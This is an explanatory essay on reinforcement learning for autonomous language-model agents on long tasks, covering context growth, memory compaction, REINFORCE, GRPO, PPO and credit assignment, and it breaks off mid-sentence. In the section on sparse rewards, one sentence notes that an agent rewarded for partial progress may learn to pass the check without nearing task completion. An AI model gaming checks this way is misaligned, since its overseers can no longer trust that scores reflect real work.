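# Reinforcement learning for autonomous language-model agents on long tasks: what it trains and how autonomy is measured

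## Agents, long tasks and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. AI developers now apply it to agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A coding agent, for example, can search through a software project, edit files, run the tests and try again, sometimes for hundreds of actions.

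On long tasks, unlike most short ones, the record of what the agent has done and seen outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the model or the software around it has to select what to keep. Researchers disagree about how far training teaches the model to make that selection itself.

### One coding agent at work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works internally. The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and controls what information it receives. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the file that introduces the project.

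The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools (including a shell for running commands), a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the request. The model responds with some reasoning and a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the prompt, and sends the prompt back. With the file now in the prompt, the model can ask for an edit, and the harness appends the result of that too. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. If the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed (Bolin's example), the loop starts again with everything so far still in the prompt.

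Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's request to the agent's final message, while other authors use it for a single round of reasoning, action and observation. In reinforcement learning, a single round is usually called a "step".

The prompt grows with every step. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, counting both input and output. Tool output fills most of the window. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that in SWE-agent, an open-source harness for coding agents, observations (the tool output) made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step.

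An agent's context can grow very fast. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for people who build on Anthropic's models, describes a test in which a research agent had to compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The first call to the model contained 1,058 tokens. The second, after the agent had read four documents, contained 166,043, and the fifth and last contained 335,279, roughly 96% of them from the documents. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped after three calls. The model tested had a million-token window and finished, but a bigger window only solves part of the problem, because models recall details less reliably as the context fills up and every call has to process all of it.

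Trimming the history can also increase computation. Providers reuse computation from an earlier call when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, which keeps the amount of computation for sampling from growing quadratically over a conversation. Deleting something from the middle forces the provider to reprocess everything after it. Codex therefore appends to its history where it can and leaves earlier messages unchanged.

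### What reinforcement learning changes

Suppose the same agent has to fix a bug, and the project has tests that fail until the bug is gone. The model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including every action and observation. When the attempt ends, the trainer runs the tests and assigns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. A single score at the end like this is called an outcome reward. The trainer then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in successful trajectories more probable and those in failed ones less so. The updated model attempts more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

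Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of the field, formalise the agent's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model of acting step by step without seeing everything that matters. Its parts, for the coding agent, are:

- The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the environment at step $t$, including files that the agent has never opened.
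- The observation $o_t = O(s_t)$ is the part of the state that the agent gets to see, such as the output of a command.
- The action $a_t$ is either plain text or a tool call. Only tool calls fetch information or alter the environment.
- The transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state after an action.
- The reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the score for a step, which may be zero everywhere except at the end.
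- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $T$ is the number of steps.

Training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected total reward over trajectories $\tau$ drawn from the policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of one trajectory, in which each step's reward counts a little less than the one before:

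$$R(\tau) = R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

The information the policy has when it picks an action matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues condition the action on the current observation. Lindenbauer and colleagues condition it on the whole history of reasoning, actions and observations. This is closer to how Codex works and makes more sense in theory, because under partial observation the latest observation is usually not enough to act well on. For example, a test log at step 40 is of little use to an agent that no longer has the code it read at step 3. But once a harness starts trimming the history, the model no longer receives all of it. If $c_t$ is the context the model receives at step $t$, the policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$, and managing memory means determining $c_t$.

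The simplest way to improve the policy is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Zhang and colleagues state it for a single response; over several steps it becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

The left-hand side is the direction to move the weights that raises the expected reward fastest. $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of one trajectory, $b$ is a baseline, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable in context $c_t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. If the agent fixes this kind of bug three times in eight, a sensible baseline is 0.375. A success then makes its actions more probable with weight 0.625, and a failure makes its actions less probable with weight 0.375. The difference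 $R(\tau) - b$ is a crude form of the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the baseline. Every step of a trajectory gets the same multiplier, including wasted steps, so credit assignment (working out which actions deserve the credit) is hard on long tasks.

The sum contains only terms for the model's own outputs. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. Training therefore directly changes only the probabilities of what the model writes, not those of what the tools return.

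### From ratings to tasks with many steps

Language models first learn to imitate large bodies of text, and then often a smaller set of written demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues describe an early use of reinforcement learning in which people compared responses and training steered the model towards the ones they preferred. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 later drew attention to rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematical problem. After that, developers used reinforcement learning to train agents on multi-step tasks with tools.

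In the notation above, the first two kinds of training both have $T = 1$, with one prompt, one response and one score. For agents, $T$ is larger than 1, and the objective changes from the quality of a response to the total reward of a trajectory. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter survey, also treats this change as the defining one. When $T = 1$, no observations build up between steps, so there is little need to decide who manages them.

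### What "long" and "autonomous" mean

A task can be long in human working time, number of actions, or running time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. Lindenbauer and colleagues capped the number of actions at 250 steps per run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports running time, with a median of about 45 seconds per turn for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

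These measures can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The same Anthropic study cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours half the time. It also reports a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes in Claude Code. The study warns against comparing the two figures directly, since the first measures difficulty and the second measures elapsed time. A faster model shortens the run without making the task any easier. None of the three measures shows how much memory a task needs, either. He's agent used more than 300,000 tokens in five calls, while an agent whose commands return one line each could run for hundreds of steps on far fewer tokens.

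"Autonomy" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either what an agent is able to do without help or what its users let it do without help. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Under this scheme, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that does simple calculations unattended has a lot. During a Codex conversation, for example, the user can change when the agent must ask for permission, while the model stays the same.

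Reinforcement learning most directly affects an agent's ability to carry out long tasks. How much of that ability the agent gets to use also depends on the product and on users' trust, so Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product. But training affects this use too, because Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which changes how often it stops.

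### Three arrangements for memory

Memory management means deciding what to keep, where to keep it, when to discard it and when to look it up. Agent builders divide these decisions between the harness and the model in roughly three ways.

**The harness manages memory.** Lindenbauer and colleagues tested what they call observation masking, in which the harness replaces every tool output older than the last ten steps with a short placeholder and leaves the model's reasoning and actions in place. Anthropic offers developers a similar feature, which by default starts clearing old tool results once the context passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent. Neither method uses a model to judge what is worth keeping. If the agent needs a cleared file again, it has to reopen it. Masking slows the growth of the context but does not bound it, because the reasoning and actions keep accumulating.

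**The model writes a summary when the harness triggers compaction.** Replacing a long history with a shorter version is called compaction. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the harness waits until 31 steps have accumulated, has a model summarize the oldest 21, and keeps the last ten unchanged. Codex triggers compaction when the token count passes a limit; in an early version, the user had to type a command. Because the model writes the summary, what survives depends on its judgement and the instructions it gets. In a test by He on the research agent, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced the earlier history. It contained all three of the central facts that He looked for, but none of three figures from the documents' appendices. This was a single run, with test questions chosen to bring out the contrast, but it illustrates the risk that a summary may omit a detail that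 looks minor at the time but that a later step needs.

**The model chooses what to store and when.** Anthropic's memory tool lets the model create, view, edit, rename and delete files outside the context window. The model calls it like any other tool, and these calls are memory actions. The notes remain available after compaction and after the session ends. How much the model chooses varies. A prompt can include an instruction to take a note after every batch of documents, as He's prompt did with a simpler note-taking tool. An agent that follows this instruction chooses less than one that takes the note unprompted. Cui and colleagues remark that attempts to attach external memory to language models typically rely on fixed rules, with no learned control over storage and retrieval.

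In each arrangement, training can directly change only the behaviour that has a term in the policy gradient. A fixed masking rule does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of the gradient just as the environment does. The model can still adapt to the rule. For instance, it might learn to copy an important line from a file into its reasoning before the harness masks the file, which would be a kind of learned memory skill even though the harness nominally does all the managing. A summary has its own term if the model in training writes it and the trainer counts it among the actions, but not if a separate frozen model writes it. Memory actions are ordinary tool calls, so they have terms too. A term only means that training *could* improve the behaviour. Whether it does depends on whether better notes lead to noticeably better rewards.

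It is disputed whether reinforcement learning improves agents on long tasks by teaching the policy to shape its own $c_t$ or by making it better at acting on a $c_t$ that the harness prepares. Zhang and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning turns abilities such as memory from hand-built modules into learned behaviour. Results from Lindenbauer and colleagues are a reason to want careful evidence for that, because they changed agents' costs and, in some cases, solve rates by changing only the harness, without any training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% with its full history at $1.29 per problem, 54.8% with masking at $0.61, and 53.8% with summaries at $0.64. The differences in solve rate are well within the margin of error, but masking and summaries each cut the cost by about half. The solve rate varied more with Gemini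 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, falling from 40.4% with the full history to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries. If an experiment changes the harness and the weights together, shifts of that size could be mistaken for an effect of training.

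## What theory says about learning from one reward at the end of a long task

We can settle part of the dispute over memory from the policy gradient alone, without experiments. It shows which behaviour a final reward can change and lets us estimate how strong the training signal is. On long tasks the signal is usually weak, mainly because successes are rare and one score is the only feedback on hundreds of actions.

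### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail. It then completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and a 500-step task with probability $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, or about one attempt in 150. If training raised its reliability to 99.9% per step, it would complete the 500-step task 61% of the time. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore greatly increase success on long tasks. But an agent that starts at 99% rarely completes the 500-step task, so training has few successes to reinforce.

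These assumptions are crude, though a simple model of time horizons also uses a constant failure rate. The arithmetic may be too pessimistic because agents can often undo their mistakes, as when a coding agent sees a test fail and reverts its last edit. But errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs by hand and estimated that the agent was repeating or building on earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation). The paper notes that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. I would treat the 0.7% as an illustration of how fast success can fall as tasks get longer, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

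### Comparing attempts with each other: GRPO

REINFORCE needs a baseline, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets one by running the same task several times. With $G$ attempts and total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets this same number.

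If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$, so the successful attempt has an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx 2.65$ and each failure has $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. This uses the population form of the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The sample form, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives 2.47 and −0.35.

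With four successes in eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A lone success in eight therefore counts more than twice as much as a success on a task where half the attempts succeed, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages most when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among the biases of GRPO. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving out the division, which gives 0.875 and −0.125 for one success in eight, helped on its harder tasks and made little difference on the others.

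If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so trainers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, and all eight advantages are zero. At a success rate of 0.7%, all eight attempts fail in $(1 - 0.0066)^8 \approx 95\%$ of groups. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model, and that penalty can still change the weights, but it contains no information about the task. On the 100-step task, by contrast, about 97% of groups contain both successes and failures.

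Larger groups help, but a group would need about 105 attempts at the 500-step task for an even chance of at least one success. Developers can instead start with easier tasks or reward partial progress. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), for example, adds a reward at the end of each intermediate turn. To reward partial progress, developers have to write a check for it, and the agent may learn to pass that check without getting closer to finishing the task.

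### Predicting the result along the way: PPO

The main alternative is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). For language models, trainers usually pair it with a critic, a second learned model that predicts future reward from the current situation. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

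Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward at that step. For agents, the input $s_t$ is in practice the context the model sees, not the full hidden state of the environment. The change in the prediction, plus any reward received, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these changes into an estimate of the advantage:

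$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on what happened later in the attempt rather than on the critic's next prediction.

For example, an agent might make a four-step attempt to fix a bug. The critic predicts a 50% chance of success before steps 1 and 2. At step 2 the agent deletes a file it needs, and the prediction drops to 10%, where it stays until the attempt fails. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the advantages of the four steps are 0, −0.4, 0 and −0.1, so the deletion gets most of the blame. With $\lambda = 1$ they are −0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, so the harmless first step gets as much blame as the deletion. GRPO would give all four steps the same advantage.

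The drawback of $\lambda = 0$ is that it relies entirely on the critic. If the critic hasn't learned that the deleted file matters, its prediction doesn't change and the deletion isn't penalized. With $\lambda = 1$ (and no discounting), the gradient estimate is right on average even when the critic is wrong, but it varies a lot between attempts. The variance grows with task length because the final result mixes the effect of one action with the effects of everything before and after it.

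Once it has the advantages, PPO makes several small updates from the same batch of attempts. For each action it computes $\rho$, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent took it, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy. GRPO normally uses the same clipped objective and differs only in how it computes the advantage.

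A critic does not solve the shortage of successes. If 149 attempts in 150 fail, an accurate critic predicts a value near zero almost everywhere, so a failed attempt produces little prediction error. PPO can extract more information than GRPO from a failure where the agent had a real chance of success and lost it, but some attempts must succeed before the critic can learn to assign a higher value to such states.

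### Credit for single steps and turns

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, makes credit more precise without a critic. It starts all the attempts in a group from the same state, looks for states that recur within the group, and compares what the agent did there. The total advantage is

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

where $A^E$ is the GRPO-style advantage of the whole attempt and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. For $A^S$, the trainer collects all visits to the same state, takes the discounted reward that followed each visit, and subtracts the average (optionally dividing by the standard deviation).

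In an example from the paper, two attempts reach the same page of search results in a shop. One agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. The other clicks "next page" and fails. Suppose the reward arrives three steps after the right click and five steps after the wrong one, with a discount of 0.95 per step. The discounted rewards are then 0.86 for the right click, 0.77 for the wrong click and 0 for "next page". Without the division, their step-level advantages are +0.31, +0.23 and −0.54. This order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from it. According to *PGPO* (2026), this happens because the step-level advantage still depends on the outcome of the step's own trajectory. If the whole group fails, these advantages are also zero, so GiGPO doesn't help with the 95% of groups without a success.

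When successes are common enough, GiGPO's gains are large. Using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and groups of eight, Feng and colleagues raised the success rate from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.1% on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. The extra calculations took about half a second in a training round of roughly six minutes. The drawback is variance, since many comparisons involve only a few visits. The method also depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the step-level groups contained just one visit. I expect far fewer repeats in a real software project, because two agents that have edited the same file differently are in different states. Without repeats, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

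Looser matching can group agents that are in different states. *PGPO* implements GiGPO by matching the text of the current observation, so two agents looking at the same page count as in the same state even if only one has done the preparatory work. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) criticises grouping by repeated states for this reason. This matters especially for memory, since two agents can look at the same file with very different summaries of what they did earlier.

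*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critic but uses it to evaluate whole turns, where a turn is one response to one observation. Ordinary PPO for language models treats each token as an action. The next state is then usually the old state plus one token, but after a tool call it is the old state plus a whole block of output. Li and colleagues argue that this irregularity makes the critic hard to train. Turn-PPO treats the entire response as one action, with one advantage.

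Discounting also becomes practical when it is applied per turn instead of per token. A factor of 0.999 per token leaves a reward 10,000 tokens away with about 0.005% of its weight, whereas the same factor per turn leaves a reward 50 turns away with 95%.

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
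| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The figures are average rewards, which are comparable only within a task. Most of the benefit comes from having a critic that keeps training from collapsing. Moving from tokens to turns adds little on WebShop and more on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Li and colleagues had to give the critic a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and found that slight changes could make training fail.

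Feng and colleagues got a less favourable result for ordinary PPO. On ALFWorld, PPO scored 54.4% with the 1.5B model, well below GRPO, but slightly higher than GRPO with a 7B model (80.4% against 77.6%). They used the same settings for all methods, which may have hurt PPO because its critic needs a lot of tuning. So I don't think these experiments establish that either family is better in general. The tasks were also fairly short. An ALFWorld attempt has at most 50 steps, and the WebShop prompt that Li and colleagues print allows ten actions.

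### Which tokens training can reach

Now suppose that the history outgrows the context window once, at step $k$, and that a summary $m$ replaces the history $h$. If the model in training writes the summary, the policy gradient has three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\Big(\sum_{t<k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h) + \sum_{t \ge k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big)\Big]$$

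The sums cover the actions before and after compaction, and the middle term covers the summary $m$. From step $k$ on, the context $c_t$ contains $m$ in place of most of $h$. The middle term is missing if a fixed rule or a frozen model produces $m$, or if the trainer leaves the summary's tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

| Who writes the summary | Update to earlier actions | Update to the summary | Update to later actions |
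|---|---|---|---|
| The harness or a frozen model | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model in training, with the summary in the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model in training, with the summary left out of the loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nobody, because the task fits in the window | Yes | There is none | There are none |

When the harness writes the summary, the model can thus still adapt to it, both before and after compaction.

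Training software has to account for the points where an agent rewrites its history. *MOLT* (2026), a framework for training agents, records each token with the context in which the model produced it and starts a new segment at each rewrite. All segments of an attempt share the attempt's reward. Joining the segments into one sequence would pair later actions with a context the model never had.

*AutoCompact* (2026) goes further and makes compaction a tool the model can call at any point. The decision to call it, the summary and the coding actions all get the same advantage, based only on whether the final code passes the tests. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) let the harness trigger compaction but include the summary in the loss. They avoid a separate reward for good summaries because a hand-written measure of quality might miss details the agent will need.

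When the task fits in the context window, the trainer can still give the model a note-taking tool. But everything in the notes would also be in the context, so the reward would do little to train the model to take good notes.

### When an outcome reward can train memory

Being in the loss is necessary for a direct signal but not sufficient. Let $q(h, m)$ be the probability that the agent eventually succeeds if summary $m$ replaces history $h$, and let $\bar{q}(h)$ be the average of this probability over the summaries the model might write. The expected update to the summary is

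$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q(h, m) - \bar{q}(h))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)\big]$$

If every summary the model is likely to write gives the same chance of success, the bracket is zero and the model learns nothing about summaries from the reward. The reward is therefore useful only if the agent must sometimes rely on stored information, its summaries differ in relevant ways, and those differences sometimes decide the outcome. The last condition fails when a task is so easy that the agent succeeds with any summary, or so hard that no summary helps. The same reasoning applies to notes, deletions and searches through stored files.

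*CompactionRL* offers some evidence that the content of summaries matters. Li, Hou and colleagues kept the acting model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 49.0% with the worst of three summarisers, 50.5% when the acting model wrote its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best. They tested on 200 of the 500 problems, so the gap between the best and worst is about 13 problems, or 6.5 percentage points, and ordinary sampling error on such a gap is around five points. The result is therefore not strong evidence for the size of the effect.

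Even a real effect is hard to see in single attempts. Suppose half of an agent's summaries include the path of a crucial file, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the path and 40% without it. Against a baseline of 0.5, a summary with the path has an expected advantage of +0.1, but its measured advantage is +0.5 in 60% of attempts and −0.5 in the rest. The noise is about five times the signal, so it takes around 100 such attempts for the average to be two standard errors above zero. For a gap of 6.5 percentage points, like the one in *CompactionRL*, it takes more than 900.

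*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) also describes the task reward as a noisy signal for compaction, since the effect of a summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. It adds a more direct reward for summaries that leave the agent's subsequent behaviour unchanged. An agent can still learn from the noisy task reward. If including file paths in its summaries helps on thousands of different tasks, the small advantages add up while the noise partly cancels.

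Summaries are also short, which causes a problem that *FoldAct* (2025) calls "gradient dilution". If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they get only about 10% of the total gradient. *FoldAct* therefore computes separate losses for summaries and actions. *CompactionRL* instead gives every token equal weight, because averaging by segment would make attempts with more compactions count for more. I find this hard to settle from theory. A larger weight on the summaries keeps the actions from dominating the gradient, but it amplifies the summaries' noise along with their signal.

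A critic could in principle evaluate a summary immediately, by comparing the predicted chance of success just before and just after compaction. *CompactionRL* has a critic but doesn't use it this way. It computes advantages within each segment, with the final reward placed at the segment's end, and then shrinks them according to how many of the model's tokens came later. Without the shrinking, an early summary would be treated as though it came right before the end of the task. The method approximates the full calculation, which would link the segments and prevent the trainer from processing them in parallel. The summary's advantage therefore still comes from comparing the final result with the critic's prediction.

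### Four tests of trained memory

A rise in success after training can't show by itself that the model has learned to manage its memory, because the actions before and after compaction have improved too. Four tests together would make a good case:

1. The memory behaviour becomes more frequent or better over the course of training.
2. Changing what the agent has stored changes how often it succeeds.
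3. Training without a signal for the memory behaviour, with everything else the same, gives worse results.
4. The skill carries over to tasks or harnesses that were not part of training.

More frequent note-taking is, on its own, weak evidence that notes help. GRPO gives every action in a successful attempt the same positive advantage, so a useless note becomes more probable if the attempt happens to succeed. These chance effects should cancel out over many attempts, but a training run has a limited number of them.

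To test whether the content of the notes matters, a researcher can delete them, swap in notes from another attempt, or change the summariser as *CompactionRL* did. If the success rate doesn't change, the agent wasn't relying on the notes. If it falls, the notes mattered, though the model may have been able to write equally good ones before training.

Removing the direct training signal for summaries comes closest to testing the disputed question. *CompactionRL* includes a variant that compacts the history during training as usual but leaves the summaries out of the loss. The difference between this variant and the full method measures what the direct signal adds. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the same weights produce actions and summaries. A model that learns to understand software better may also write better summaries, even without any reward for writing them.

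Transfer to new tasks shows whether an agent has learned a general skill or adapted to one set-up. *CompactionRL* trains on one collection of software problems and evaluates on two other coding benchmarks. This change is real but modest, because in both training and evaluation the agents do technical work in a terminal, with at most three compactions per attempt. Success on those benchmarks would tell us little about, for example, a research agent that keeps its own files for a week.

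### Does a task have to be cheaply repeatable?

The discussion so far assumes that the trainer can run as many attempts as it likes. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning can teach only tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a deterministic, resettable simulator.

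Patel's main example is computer use, where an agent operates ordinary websites and applications. It is often easy to check the result, such as whether an order went through, yet he sees much slower progress there than in coding. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout. Building a company, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election is harder still, because an attempt can take months or years and nobody can restore the starting conditions. Patel attributes the problem to how much more experience models need during training than people do.

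Exact replay of a task helps, but it isn't a general requirement. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task to compute a baseline, and GiGPO also needs those attempts to start from the same state. PPO needs neither, and Li, Zhou and colleagues found that it worked best with one attempt per question and a wider variety of questions. *CompactionRL* also runs each task once per batch. The policy gradient doesn't require a deterministic environment either, although randomness adds noise.

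All of these methods need many attempts. The longer WebShop runs in *Turn-PPO* used 256 attempts per round for 200 rounds, or roughly 51,000 attempts, for a simple shopping task. With a critic, training can use single attempts at many lawsuits instead of repeated attempts at one, but no developer can run 51,000 real lawsuits for practice. I think Patel is right about this, at least for training directly on such tasks with current methods.

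The evidence from computer use is weaker. Patel mentions other possible causes of slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data and the amount of context that video takes up. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build faithful copies of popular applications. WebShop is already such a copy, with over 1.1 million products, and agents learn to shop in it. Li, Zhou and colleagues leave real websites to future work, so their results don't show whether agents would do as well on a real shopping site.

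The main question is whether skills learned on repeatable tasks carry over to unrepeatable ones. If practice on software projects also raised an agent's reliability on other work from 99% to 99.9% per step, an agent that almost never finished a 500-step task would finish it more often than not, without having practised it. Patel calls this an open empirical question and leans towards doubt. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse when developers train them on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which concerns context length, not task length.

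Memory is difficult to train because the tasks that need it most are long, which makes them hard to repeat many times. Developers can partly avoid this problem by shrinking the context window. *CompactionRL* trained its smaller model with a budget of 64,000 tokens, so the agent had to summarise even on tasks of moderate length. This lets the agent practise summarising more often, but only on moderately long histories, so it may not learn what to keep from a project that lasts for weeks.

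## Experiments that train agents to act over many steps

Zhang and colleagues name six abilities that reinforcement learning can improve in an agent: planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, self-improvement and perception. Most training experiments measure only whether the agent finished the task, and progress in any of the six could raise the completion rate. Researchers have to examine the agent's intermediate steps to find out which ability changed. Leaving memory aside, the evidence for the other five is uneven.

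### Which behaviours changed

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, made one of the more direct comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model, to imitate 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 343 everyday tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, and compared 100 trajectories from the imitation-only model with 100 from the final one.

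Tool use clearly changed. The share of tool calls going to the general-purpose shell fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, and the model used dedicated tools more. In the Codex harness, the final model also used more of the tools each task required, more often reread its edits to check them, and more often solved a task after a command had failed.

Yu and colleagues' recovery measure is of limited use because it counts any case where a command fails and the agent still solves the task. A model that solves more tasks for any reason will therefore tend to score higher. Even so, recovery was the weakest of the measured abilities after training, and they suspect that it needs dedicated data or methods. Rereading one's own edits is a cleaner measure, since an agent can do it whether or not it solves the task. But the comparison doesn't show how much the extra checking contributed to success.

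Checking and recovery are also the closest these experiments come to self-improvement, but they happen within a single attempt. None of the experiments in this section tests whether an agent gets better from one task to the next.

For perception, the same project trained an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots. After imitation training, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 34.4% to 37.7% on desktop tasks (OSWorld-Verified) and, on website tasks, from 57.4% to 63.0% (Online-Mind2Web) and from 61.5% to 72.3% (WebVoyager). These gains may have come from better perception of the screen, better decisions about what the model already saw, or both.

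Some of the evidence on reasoning is negative. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and used 100 mathematical problems without tools as a control. The search training did not carry over to mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 84 of the 100 both before and after training.

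### Learning from test results in AppWorld

AppWorld simulates everyday applications. The agent operates them by writing Python code and reading the output, often for dozens of steps. Unit tests then check whether the applications ended up in the right state. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) used AppWorld to train a 32-billion-parameter model with a method called LOOP.

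LOOP keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the critic with a leave-one-out baseline. It compares each of $K$ attempts at a task with the average of the others:

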